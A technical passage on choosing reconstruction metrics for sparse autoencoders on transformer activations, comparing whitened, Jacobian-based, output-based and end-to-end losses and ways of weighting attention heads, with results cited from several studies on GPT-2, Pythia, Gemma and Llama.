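A pattern loss also doesn't measure what the head copies. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and 5% on a useful token. Raising the 5% to 10% adds 0.017 nats to the loss but roughly doubles what the head writes to the residual stream. Explaining the output requires a value term or a loss on the output itself.

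This approach is more demanding in practice than using a fixed matrix. As with exact score errors, training needs whole texts, and one layer of GPT-2 small has about 6.3 million scores for a text of 1,024 tokens. Learning queries and keys together is also harder to optimise than fitting either alone.

A residual-stream autoencoder could avoid most of these drawbacks by using a fixed matrix, the average of $\Gamma$ over many texts. This would keep the attention weighting and ignore shifts common to all keys, but it would miss new attention to positions that the head normally ignores. Computing $\Gamma$ with weights of $0.9 A_j + 0.1/T$, where $T$ is the number of positions, would give those positions some influence. This compromise is untested, and so is training mostly on a score-weighted loss and then briefly on the exact KL. For a general dictionary of the residual stream, the fixed matrix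 seems the better starting point. If an autoencoder trained with it reproduces the attention of a few heads badly, the exact pattern loss makes more sense for those heads, using training texts that contain the competing tokens they have to tell apart.

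## Whitened losses and losses based on the effect on later layers

A metric matrix can come from the statistics of the activations, or from how much an error changes later layers, instead of from an attention head. These metrics don't require choosing a head in advance, but they can give very little weight to a direction that a particular head depends on.

### The whitened loss

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that gives activations equal variance in every direction and removes their correlations. If the activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the whitened activation is

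$$y = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

A whitened loss measures the reconstruction error in these coordinates:

$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 = e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$$

The metric matrix is therefore $M = \Sigma^{-1}$. It divides the squared error along each principal component (an eigenvector of $\Sigma$) by the variance of the activations along that component. An error of length 0.1 adds 0.0001 to the loss if it lies along a component with variance 100, and 1 if it lies along a component with variance 0.01.

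Losing a component completely adds 1 to the whitened loss on average, whatever its variance. In GPT-2 small, a head's queries depend on 64 dimensions of the whitened input, so losing all of them adds 64, or about 8% of the possible total of about 768. Under plain squared error, the share depends on the variance of the directions the head reads and can be much smaller. Whitening protects a head that reads low-variance directions, but it gives the same protection to directions that nothing reads.

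The loss also needs a floor under the smallest variances. After layer normalisation, for example, the activations have no variance along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a whitened loss with plain squared error on the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 small. The dictionaries had 16,384 features, with about 32 active per token. Deshpande fitted one set of regularised linear probes to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then compared their predictions. The difference between the predictions was 12.2 to 12.6% larger with the whitened loss. The two kinds of dictionary did not have equal reconstruction error, so whitening may not be the only cause.

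Deshpande's own method adds the disagreement between the two sets of probes to plain squared error. It reduced this disagreement by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of runs, with slightly lower squared error. A new probe can adapt to a reconstruction, but a head's matrices are fixed. If a reconstruction rotated the whole stream, new probes would work as well as before, but every head would compute the wrong queries and keys. Deshpande keeps the squared error term to prevent this.

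Even with that term, the method did worse than the plain dictionaries on sentences like the one about Mary and John. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-2's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. On ordinary text the method did better, with a KL divergence from the model's original predictions that was 1 to 2.6% lower. Deshpande did not examine individual heads, but the heads that read this part of the stream include name movers, which the task depends on. So a dictionary can improve on average and still lose information that a few heads need.

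### Whitening as preprocessing

Whitening can also change the coordinates in which an autoencoder learns its features while leaving the error metric alone. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whiten each activation before encoding it, apply the sparsity rule in whitened coordinates, and undo the whitening before computing the loss. The loss is therefore

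$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\, \hat{y}$$

which is plain squared error, with $M = I$.

They trained autoencoders on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 or 65,536 features and 500 million tokens. They report 40 configurations, 24 with ReLU encoders and 16 with TopK. The settings they list give 20 pairs of runs, one whitened and one unwhitened in each, so the 40 appears to count individual autoencoders rather than pairs.

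They evaluated the autoencoders with five measures from SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Two measure reconstruction quality and three measure interpretability. Of the latter, sparse probing measures how well a single feature predicts a labelled concept. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting features can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when predicting a profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the features for one class harms detection of that class but not of the others.

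| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

All the changes for ReLU were statistically significant. For TopK, the changes in the last two rows were not significant, and one of them was a slight decline. Targeted probe perturbation rose 372% for ReLU, but from a very low score, and the whitened ReLU autoencoders still scored below the unwhitened TopK ones on both deletion tests.

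An encoder that reads whitened activations with weights $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ computes the same thing as one that reads $x - \mu$ with weights $W_{\mathrm{enc}} \Sigma^{-1/2}$, and the decoder converts in a similar way. Every whitened autoencoder therefore has an ordinary counterpart with the same latent activations, reconstructions and squared error. If the metric stays the same, the gains from whitening must come from the sparsity rule or from the path that training takes.

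The L1 penalty is one likely cause. Suppose a feature lies along a component with standard deviation $s$, and its decoder column has unit length in whitened coordinates. In the original coordinates the column has length $s$, and with a penalty coefficient $\lambda$ the best reconstruction falls short by $\lambda / (2s)$, compared with $\lambda / 2$ without whitening. If $\lambda = 0.02$, the shortfall without whitening is 0.01 everywhere. With whitening, it is 0.001 where $s = 10$ and 0.1 where $s = 0.1$, which is a full standard deviation. Whitening weakens the penalty on features in high-variance directions and strengthens it on features in low-variance directions.

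Sarawatula and Klindt also used the same three penalty coefficients with and without whitening. Because a coefficient has a different effect after whitening, the two ReLU autoencoders in a pair may have had different L0, which could explain part of their difference on the deletion tests.

TopK has no penalty and a fixed L0, so the penalty cannot explain its gain in sparse probing. Gradient descent is a better candidate, because its path depends on the coordinates. At the start of training, an encoder in ordinary coordinates responds most to directions with high variance, and these responses determine which $k$ features stay active. In whitened coordinates, an activation is large if it is unusual for its direction. A feature that responds to a weak but distinctive signal can then be among the $k$ and receive training, although the loss gives that signal no extra weight.

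A small simulation is consistent with this explanation. Sarawatula and Klindt mixed two sparse signals into two-dimensional data and tried about a million possible pairs of dictionary directions. The directions that gave the sparsest activations largely matched the true ones after whitening, but not before. However, the example has only as many features as dimensions, so it is weak evidence about a dictionary with 20 times as many features as dimensions.

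Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that explained variance fell because whitening gives noisy directions the same importance as the rest. That explanation would fit a whitened loss, but their loss still gives very little weight to errors in low-variance directions. Their results are a reason to try combining whitened inputs with a head's own metric. One could train the encoder and decoder in whitened coordinates, undo the whitening, and pass the error through $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$.

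### Giving more weight to high variance

The diagonal metric of Cui and colleagues gives more weight to high-variance coordinates, the opposite of whitening. In the stronger of their two versions, a coordinate with ten times the variance of another gets 100 times the weight. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, a whitened loss would give it a tenth of the weight.

Their argument starts from a vector $f$ of true features, with more features than the activation has dimensions. The activation is $x = Ff$, where the columns of $F$ are the feature directions. An error $r$ in the features produces the reconstruction error $e = Fr$, so the weighted loss is

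$$e^\top M e = r^\top F^\top M F\, r$$

The ideal loss would be $\lVert r \rVert^2$, which requires $F^\top M F$ to be the identity matrix. No $M$ can achieve this, because $F$ has more columns than rows, but some choices come closer. For a diagonal $M$, Cui and colleagues argue for smaller weights on coordinates that mix many features, using low variance as a proxy for mixing.

Without the restriction to diagonal matrices, the same argument leads to whitening. The matrix that brings $F^\top M F$ closest to the identity, by the sum of squared differences, is $M = (F F^\top)^{-1}$. Cui and colleagues assume that the features are independent and identically distributed, which makes the covariance $\Sigma$ of $x$ proportional to $F F^\top$ and the best $M$ proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$. Real features have very different frequencies and strengths, so this only weakly supports whitening, but it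 does show that the preference for high variance comes from the proxy rather than from the rest of the theory.

For their experiment on language models, Cui and colleagues describe the variances as those of the autoencoder's own features, but their loss requires one weight for each input coordinate. It is therefore unclear exactly which weighting produced the higher interpretability scores.

### The local interaction basis

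The covariance of the activations contains no information about what the model does with them. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, combine it with information about the next layer. They look for a set of axes that leaves out directions the model doesn't use and keeps the interactions between neighboring layers sparse. For each layer, the method has three steps:

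1. Centre and whiten the activations, dropping components with almost no variance.
2. Compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the current ones, for many tokens. Stack these matrices and find the singular vectors of the result.
3. Rotate the activations to align with the singular vectors, drop those with singular values near zero, and multiply the rest by their singular values.

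The procedure starts at the last layer, where it uses principal components without rescaling, and works backwards. When it reaches a given layer, it has already scaled the next layer's features by their importance to later layers. A direction that the next layer only passes along can therefore still be treated as important if a later layer uses it.

The method implies a metric for reconstruction errors. Let $J$ be the Jacobian in the original coordinates and $G = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$ its average product over the data. In whitened coordinates the Jacobian becomes $J\Sigma^{1/2}$, so the squared length of an error after all three steps is

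$$(\Sigma^{-1/2} e)^\top\, \big(\Sigma^{1/2} G\, \Sigma^{1/2}\big)\, (\Sigma^{-1/2} e) = e^\top G\, e$$

apart from any dropped directions. Whitening affects which axes the method chooses, but it cancels out of the metric. What remains is the expected squared change in the next layer's features, to first order.

The approach worked fairly well on toy models. In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, Bushnaq and colleagues found about 14 irrelevant features among the middle layer's principal components, compared with three in the new basis. In small image classifiers, one direction in each layer captured most of the distinction between animals and vehicles.

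On GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, the features were no easier to interpret than principal components. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions in the middle of the network mostly encoded a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions between layers while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below 0.1, but they could remove nearly as many with principal components.

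They suspect the problem was assuming that a layer has no more features than dimensions. This assumption comes from the basis, not the metric, so a sparse autoencoder could use $G$ without it. However, $G$ takes considerable compute. For GPT-2 small, computing the Jacobians for 512,000 tokens took around 24 GPU-hours, while computing $\Sigma$ needs only a forward pass.

### Metrics from the model's output

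One can also measure an error by its effect on the model's predictions. If $g$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $x$, a small error $e$ changes the loss by about $g \cdot e$ in size. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g \cdot e)^2\big] = e^\top M e, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

for a fixed error $e$. This $M$ is the average outer product of gradients. It has the same form as $G$, but with a single gradient per token instead of one for each feature of the next layer.

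In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) compared this approximation with plain length by adding random vectors to GPT-2's activations. The length of a vector correlated only weakly with the change in cross-entropy, and the effect of vectors of the same length varied by as much as a factor of 1,000 depending on their direction. The gradient predicted the change much better, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

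They nonetheless kept gradients out of the loss, because they found such training unstable and expensive. Instead, they changed how a TopK encoder selects its features. If $z$ contains the activations before selection, the encoder keeps the $k$ features with the largest values of

$$z + \beta\, z \odot \lvert W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\top g \rvert$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The second term estimates how much the cross-entropy would change if the feature were missing, and $\beta$ sets its influence. The autoencoder still minimises squared error, but it has to do so with features that matter to the output.

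In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this method gave about the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK and did slightly less damage to the model's predictions. With 32 active features, 34% of the features in its dictionary were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. When Olmo and colleagues added a feature's direction to the stream, the probability of the tokens most associated with that direction rose over five times as much on average as it did with TopK features. Human raters found the features about as interpretable as those from TopK.

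The selection rule has a serious drawback for explaining a head. The gradient of the cross-entropy depends on the actual next token, so that token can influence which features are active, even though it cannot affect a head's score at the current position.

A related metric avoids the need for the true next token. Let $p$ be the model's output probabilities and $J$ the Jacobian of the output logits (the scores before the final softmax). For a small error, the KL divergence between the original and the changed predictions is approximately

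$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) J\, e$$

This is the attention-pattern approximation with output probabilities in place of attention weights. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes this metric, called the Fisher metric, and argues that minimising squared error need not preserve the distances that matter to predictions. It does not use the metric in its experiments.

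*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests the approximation on dictionary features by removing single features from a TopK autoencoder in layer 12 of Pythia-410M and comparing the predicted KL divergence with the true one. Over 303 removals, the prediction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the true divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation alone.

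A feature's activation already predicts the effect of removing it well, which is some support for plain squared error. If decoder columns have unit length, removing a feature causes an error whose length equals its activation. Length seems to predict the effect of such an error better than it predicts the effect of a random vector, though Olmo and colleagues measured changes in cross-entropy, not KL divergence. The experiment also computes a new metric for every context. A single matrix for training would have to average over contexts, and would presumably be less accurate in each.

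Both output metrics give little weight to any direction when the model is almost certain of the next token. With two possible tokens, the variance $p(1-p)$ in the Fisher metric is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.0099 when one token has a probability of 99%. If a name mover head is what makes the model so certain, a small error in the head's query hardly changes the prediction. The metric therefore gives little weight to the direction the query depends on in the cases where the head works best.

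### End-to-end training

Gradient-based approximations are unnecessary if training runs the rest of the model. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) freeze the model's weights, insert the reconstruction into the stream, and compute the model's output. They then minimise the KL divergence from the original output plus an L1 penalty. This end-to-end loss has no reconstruction error term.

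Braun and colleagues worried that a reconstruction could produce the right output through the wrong computation. For example, it might use a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. They therefore also trained a version with downstream reconstruction, which adds the squared error of the stream at every later layer. If $a^{(m)}$ is the original stream at layer $m$ and $\hat{a}^{(m)}$ the stream after the replacement at layer $l$, the extra term is

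$$\frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{m=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(m)} - a^{(m)} \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. They trained all three kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2 small with an initial dictionary of 46,080 features, and compared three from layer 6 that did similar damage to the model's predictions.

| Training loss | L0 | Live features | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local (plain squared error) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
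| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, between 50 and 300, autoencoders trained with either new loss did less than 45% as much damage as those trained with the local loss. Training with the new losses took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the local autoencoders a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably narrow the gap.

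The pure end-to-end features, however, depended heavily on the random seed. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds had similar L0 and did similar damage, but learned quite different dictionaries. A researcher who used these features to explain a head's attention could therefore get a different explanation from each training run. Dictionaries trained with squared error, either local or downstream, were much more consistent across seeds.

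The residual connection probably explains some of the downstream version's stability. An error in layer 6 stays in the residual stream through every later layer unless something cancels it. The downstream term therefore still penalises much of the plain squared error, along with any changes the error causes in attention heads and multilayer perceptrons.

Both new losses also produced vectors that were too short. In layer 6, reconstructions at positions after the first had on average 92% of the original length with local training, 56% with downstream reconstruction and 31% with the pure end-to-end loss. This has little effect on heads that read the stream immediately, because layer normalisation restores the length. But those heads then add outputs of ordinary size to a stream that is too short. If the stream has 31% of its proper length, a head's output is about three times as large relative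 to the stream as it should be. Later heads therefore read the reconstruction and the earlier heads' outputs in the wrong proportions, even if the original error only changed the length.

Braun and colleagues found an example of what an output-based loss leaves out when they examined the first principal component before layer 10. This component separates the first position, and to a lesser extent the markers between texts, from everything else. The local autoencoder had 593 features in a cluster that pointed partly away from this direction, while the autoencoder trained with downstream reconstruction had two. At positions other than the first, the downstream autoencoder reproduced the component poorly, with a correlation of 0.26 between original and reconstruction.

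Braun and colleagues tested whether this mattered by replacing the component at those positions with its value from other texts. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, less than for any of the other leading 29 components. Training with plain squared error had devoted hundreds of features to a direction whose exact value hardly affects the model's predictions. The test does not show that every head ignores the direction, because the changes in individual heads might be small or cancel out.

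### Short fine-tuning on the output

Later work suggests that a brief final stage of training is enough to get much of the benefit. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on squared error and then added a KL divergence term on the model's output for the last 25 million tokens. At every step, Karvonen rescaled the KL term to equal the squared error, so the sparsity penalty kept its relative weight. On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, the final stage cut the gap in cross-entropy between the original model and the reconstruction by 20 to 50%.

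In most cases, the short stage matched or beat training on both terms from the start and took about half the time. The exception was the sparsest setting, with 20 active features, where the short stage had not converged. Fine-tuning on the KL divergence alone gave the same cross-entropy but a much higher squared error, which is a good reason to keep both terms.

Much of the damage seems to have a simple cause, since a rank-2 change to the autoencoder's weights produced more than half of the improvement, and combining several ways of correcting the output added little. A lower output loss is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found better features. Training on both terms from the start produced different features, but these scored lower on several SAEBench tests, including the two deletion tests that Sarawatula and Klindt used. After the short stage, ReLU autoencoders were better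 at sparse probing but worse at removing spurious correlations, while the changes for TopK were smaller and less consistent.

Karvonen points out that these benchmarks favor features that are easy to interpret, and that a model's own representations may be more entangled. End-to-end features could then score worse and still be closer to what the model computes. This is harder to believe when the dictionary is trained only on an output loss, because different seeds then produce very different dictionaries, which cannot all be the one the model uses.

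The success of a short final stage also suggests that it might work to train a dictionary mostly on a head's fixed metric and only briefly on its exact attention pattern, but this has not been tested.

### When a metric hides what a head uses

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the stream has three uncorrelated directions. Direction A has a variance of 100 and matters to many parts of the model, but not to the head we want to explain. Direction B has a variance of 1 and determines where that head attends, though later layers undo most of its effect on the output. Direction C has a variance of 0.01, and no part of the model reads it. The table gives the loss from omitting each direction completely, which is its variance times its weight in the metric.

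| Metric | A | B | C | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain squared error | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Whitened loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| The head's queries | 0 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| The next layer | 100 | 10 | 0 | 9% |
| The model's output | 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2% |

With few active features, an autoencoder trained on the output would probably drop B. That would be the right choice for predicting text but not for explaining this head. A whitened loss gives B more weight, but in a real residual stream B would compete with hundreds of other directions, including many like C.

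A metric based on the next layer is measured closer to the head, but an error's effect on the head may still not show up in it. Heads in one layer add their outputs together, so if an error changes two heads' outputs by opposite vectors, the changes cancel in the stream after the layer. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, for instance, one head copies names and another suppresses the copying, so the effects of an error in a name feature they share could partly cancel.

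Saturated attention causes a different problem. When a head puts almost all its attention on one token, the Jacobian of its output with respect to the query is close to zero, although a larger error in the query could still shift attention to other tokens. End-to-end training can account for this shift because it runs the model on the actual reconstruction, but only if the shift affects the model's output and the training texts include such cases.

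For a single head, the head's own matrices are therefore the safer source for most of the metric. The later layers could still help with the directions that the head does not read. The ridge term currently weights all of these equally, through the identity matrix. One could replace most of it with the next-layer matrix $G$:

$$M = M_{\mathrm{head}} + \varepsilon\, G + \varepsilon' I$$

with $\varepsilon'$ much smaller than $\varepsilon$. The autoencoder would then use its remaining features on directions that matter elsewhere in the model, instead of on whatever has the most variance. This combination is untested, and for a large model the Jacobians could cost more than the rest of the training.

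## Setting weights across heads and layers

A dictionary trained for one head of GPT-2 small may describe its neighbours badly, because at least 576 of the stream's 768 dimensions are unread by that head. To serve several heads, the loss can add up their metrics:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_h w_h\, e^\top M_h\, e + \varepsilon \lVert e \rVert^2$$

$M_h$ is the metric matrix of head $h$, built from its projections, scores or output, and $w_h \ge 0$ is the head's weight. Training such a dictionary requires choosing which heads to include and how much to weight each one.

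### One head, one layer or every later layer

Apart from the ridge term, an error adds nothing to the summed loss only if no included head reads it. One head reads up to 192 dimensions through its three matrices, so four heads can cover the whole 768-dimensional stream. With queries alone, each head reads up to 64 dimensions, so covering the stream takes all twelve heads in a layer. The true limit is 767 dimensions, because layer normalisation removes the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A whole-layer loss therefore changes how heavily each direction is weighted but seldom gives any direction zero weight.

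The loss also weights directions more evenly as heads are added. As a rough calculation, suppose each head reads a random 192-dimensional subspace and gives every direction in it a weight of 1. For $n$ heads, the eigenvalues of the summed matrix have mean $n/4$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{3n}/4$, so their relative spread is $\sqrt{3/n}$.

| Dictionary for | Heads | Fewest possible unread dimensions | Relative spread of eigenvalues |
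|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 1 | 576 | 173% |
| One layer | 12 | 1 | 50% |
| The last six layers | 72 | 1 | 20% |

Plain squared error weights every direction equally, so its spread is zero, and adding heads with unrelated inputs moves the loss back towards it. Real heads stretch some directions much more than others, and often the same ones, which makes the summed weights less even. But if a loss over 72 heads differs much from squared error, the difference comes mostly from directions that many of the heads share. A direction that only one head uses gets about as little protection as it does under squared error.

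When one dictionary serves all later layers, layer normalisation usually shrinks its errors more at later heads, because the stream's standard deviation grows as layers add to it. If the standard deviation doubles before a head reads the stream, the squared query error falls to a quarter. The layers in between also respond to the error, which a sum of fixed matrices doesn't capture. The downstream reconstruction loss of Braun and colleagues includes both effects, but computing it requires running the rest of the model at every training step.

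### Grouped-query attention

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key map and one value map. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Each layer has 32 query heads of 128 dimensions but only eight key maps and eight value maps, so each pair serves four query heads.

The 32 query maps have 4,096 rows in total and can span the stream. The key and value maps together have only 2,048 rows, so a loss on a whole layer's keys and values ignores at least half of the stream's dimensions, whereas in GPT-2 small the same loss can cover all of them. One group here, counting its four query maps, key map and value map, reads at most 768 dimensions.

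When four query heads share each key map, code that loops over all 32 query heads and adds $\lVert W_K e \rVert^2$ for each one gives every key error four times its intended weight. But in a loss on attention scores, the repetition is correct, because one wrong key changes the scores of all four query heads. Liu and colleagues follow this reasoning in their cache compression method and add up the effects on all the attention patterns in a group before they choose directions for the shared key map.

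Value errors are harder to add up, because the outputs of the four heads are summed in the stream:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{h} W_O^h W_V \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, e_j \Big\rVert^2$$

If all four heads had the same attention pattern and output matrix, their combined error would be four times as long as one head's error, and its square would be 16 times as large. Measuring the heads separately and adding their squared errors would give only four times one head's squared error. If two heads wrote the opposite of the other two, the combined error would be zero. Liu and colleagues keep these interactions in their exact formula, which makes sense for preserving the layer's output. The separate sum seems better for explaining individual heads, because two errors that cancel in the residual stream are still errors in each head.

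Each query head can have its own weight in the query term, but the four heads in a group must share one weight for the key map. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026), which uses frozen weights to decide how heads should attend during generation, has a similar constraint. It combines each head's $W_Q$ with the group's $W_K$ and computes an effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. A low effective rank means that a few query-key directions dominate. The effective rank differs between heads, but all the heads in a group receive the same label.

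### Choosing the weights

The simplest rule sets every $w_h$ to 1. Heads with large projections then dominate the loss, whether or not they do anything important. This is a particular problem across layers. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama-3.2-3B, where an average value vector of length 1 may be the longest of any head in the first layer but the shortest in the last. With equal weights on plain value errors, the dictionary would be trained mostly to reduce errors in the last layer.

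Dividing each head's term by its projected variance removes this effect, just as it did for the queries, keys and values of one head, but it also gives heads that contribute nothing as much weight as the rest. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 open models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and chose which heads to switch off for each input. On average, they could switch off 12.2% of heads, by setting their outputs to zero, and keep accuracy within 1% of the original.

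Inactive heads could be excluded, and a short output relative to the other heads in the layer is a better sign of inactivity than being an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 measures, and relative output length was the best for eight of the 14 models. When they selected heads by attention to the first token, they could remove only 4.6% on average before accuracy fell too far. For one version of OLMo 2, the figure was 2.1%, compared with 20.6% for the best rule. They measured outputs before $W_O$, so the lengths depend partly on how a model's scale is divided between $W_V$ and $W_O$. Measuring after $W_O$ would avoid this.

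Sinks can also distort the variance. Suppose the first token's key is 100 away from the average of the other keys, whose total variance is 10. In a text of 1,000 tokens, this key adds about $100^2/1000 = 10$, which doubles the variance. The normalisation then halves the weight of every difference between ordinary tokens. Computing the variance without the first position fixes this.

A third option is to multiply the normalised weight by the measured effect of ablating the head, which is the change in the model's predictions when the head's output is set to zero or to its average. The KL divergence from the original predictions is a safer measure than the change in cross-entropy, because removing a head can help on some tokens and hurt on others, and those changes in cross-entropy would cancel. The table compares the rules for three invented heads. The last three columns give each head's share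 of the loss if the reconstruction loses the same fraction of every head's variance.

| Invented head | Projected variance | Mean ablation effect (nats) | Equal weights | Variance-normalised | Ablation-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 100 | 0.049 | 24% | 33% | 98% |
| Attention-sink head | 300 | 0.0005 | 71% | 33% | 1% |
| Multiple-choice head | 20 | 0.0005 | 5% | 33% | 1% |

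The sink head dominates under equal weights only because its projections are large. Ablation weighting corrects that but gives almost no weight to the multiple-choice head, which changes predictions by 0.5 nats on one token in 1,000 and has no effect on the others. Its mean effect is 0.0005 nats, the same as that of the sink head, which changes every prediction by that negligible amount. Averaging each head's effect over only the 0.1% of tokens where it is largest would distinguish the two heads, provided that the sample contains multiple-choice questions.

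Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work on three heads of Llama-2-7B, which found that the effect of removing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Weights measured on Wikipedia text could therefore leave out a head that the model needs for code.

Ablation also underrates heads that have substitutes. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a report on a two-week project, gives an example from GPT-2 small. In one test, an induction head put 63% of its attention on the correct token, but only 13% when the attention was computed from reconstructed vectors. The model could still repeat a sequence of random tokens very well, which the report attributes partly to the model's other induction heads. Weights based on ablating one head at a time would make each of these heads look dispensable, although together they are essential.

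Ablating a head doesn't show which of its inputs matter. A head that always attends to the previous token may be important for what it copies, even if the content of its queries makes no difference. Replacing only the queries, keys or values with those from another text would give separate weights for the query, key and value terms of the loss.

Variance normalisation seems the best starting point for a dictionary meant to explain many heads, with lower weights for heads whose outputs have small norms on every kind of text in a varied sample. Ablation effects are more useful for choosing which heads to give extra weight than for choosing which to drop.

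### Learning the allocation

The weights could also be learned during training, but they need a separate objective and a fixed total. If they were trained on the same loss as the autoencoder and only had to add up to 1, all the weight would go to the head with the smallest error.

Liu and colleagues tested a rule of this kind for cache compression. Each key or value map has one trainable score, and its $j$th direction is ranked by that score minus $j$. The method keeps the highest-ranked directions across the whole model, up to the budget. Training adjusts the scores to keep the compressed model's behavior close to the original's. To isolate the effect of allocation, they used the same candidate directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for every rule and varied only how many each map could keep. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, on which the uncompressed model scored 68.8%.

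| Allocation | 50% compression | 70% compression |
|---|---|---|
| Same fraction for every map | 65.8% | 53.2% |
| Search based on each layer's sensitivity | 66.9% | 57.8% |
| Learned thresholds (STAR-KV) | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Learned scores with a fixed budget | 67.8% | 63.4% |

A good allocation beat a uniform one by about 10 percentage points at 70% compression, but by only 2 at 50%. By analogy, weights across heads should matter most for very sparse dictionaries, where only a few active features are available to reconstruct what all the heads read.

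STAR-KV learns a threshold $\alpha_i$ for each map, discards directions below it, and adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_i e^{-\alpha_i}$ to push the thresholds up. At a stationary point of this loss, $\alpha_i = \ln \lambda - \ln g_i$, where $g_i$ is the rate at which raising the threshold damages the model's predictions. A map with twice the rate therefore gets a threshold only 0.69 lower. Liu and colleagues found that the rates were similar at the end of training, so the thresholds were almost uniform. Head weights learned with a penalty could fail in the same way and not reflect real differences between heads.

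Under the learned scores, keys received only 39 to 41% of the directions and values received the rest. In a separate test using the allocation for 70% compression, compressing only the values reduced accuracy to 65.5%, while compressing only the keys reduced it to 66.8%, even though the keys accounted for more of the memory saved. These results support giving value errors substantial weight if the goal is to preserve the model's behavior, but they offer little guidance if the goal is to explain where a head attends.

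Rank allocation is also an imperfect model of a sparse autoencoder, which can use its active features for one head on one token and for another head on the next. Learned weights would therefore probably make less difference to an autoencoder than they did to the cache. Because they are optimized for the model's output, they would also underweight rare and redundant heads, for the same reasons that ablation weights do.

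### How far features belong to single heads

Whether to train one dictionary per head depends on how many features the heads share. The best evidence that they share features comes from 2025 experiments at Anthropic, which Jermyn and colleagues describe as preliminary.

Some of these experiments used multi-token transcoders, which take the residual stream before an attention layer and predict either the layer's output or the stream after it. An encoder computes sparse features at every position. Each feature then moves between positions according to its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, whose weights form the feature's head loading vector. A decoder turns the moved features into the prediction. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version that tied each feature to one head. At equal error, the single-head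 version usually needed two to four times the L0. Its features also looked worse and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

This suggests that many features are spread over several heads, although part of the advantage may come from the mixtures themselves. Their weights can be negative, so a feature can subtract one head's pattern from another's and attend in ways that no single head does. For example, a common type of feature attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

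In another experiment in the series, Jermyn and colleagues trained an encoder only to reconstruct activations, as in an ordinary autoencoder, and then moved its features through single heads. Except at very low L0 and high error, this did about as well as or substantially worse than the single-head transcoders, whose encoders learned from the attention task. The features were also much harder to interpret. These results support the general idea of fitting features to what attention does with them, although the experiment did not use the head's matrices in the loss.

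To look for sharing across layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the concatenated value vectors of several heads, using layer 4, layer 10 and both layers together. At equal error, the two-layer SAE needed about half the combined L0 of the other two. Complete overlap would give about this saving, because a feature active in both layers adds to the combined L0 twice when the layers have separate dictionaries. This could happen without the heads cooperating, since the residual stream can carry a feature from layer 4 to layer 10, where other heads read it again. Either explanation favours sharing a residual-stream dictionary across the two layers. But layers 4 and 10 also had the clearest induction heads, so other pairs may overlap less.

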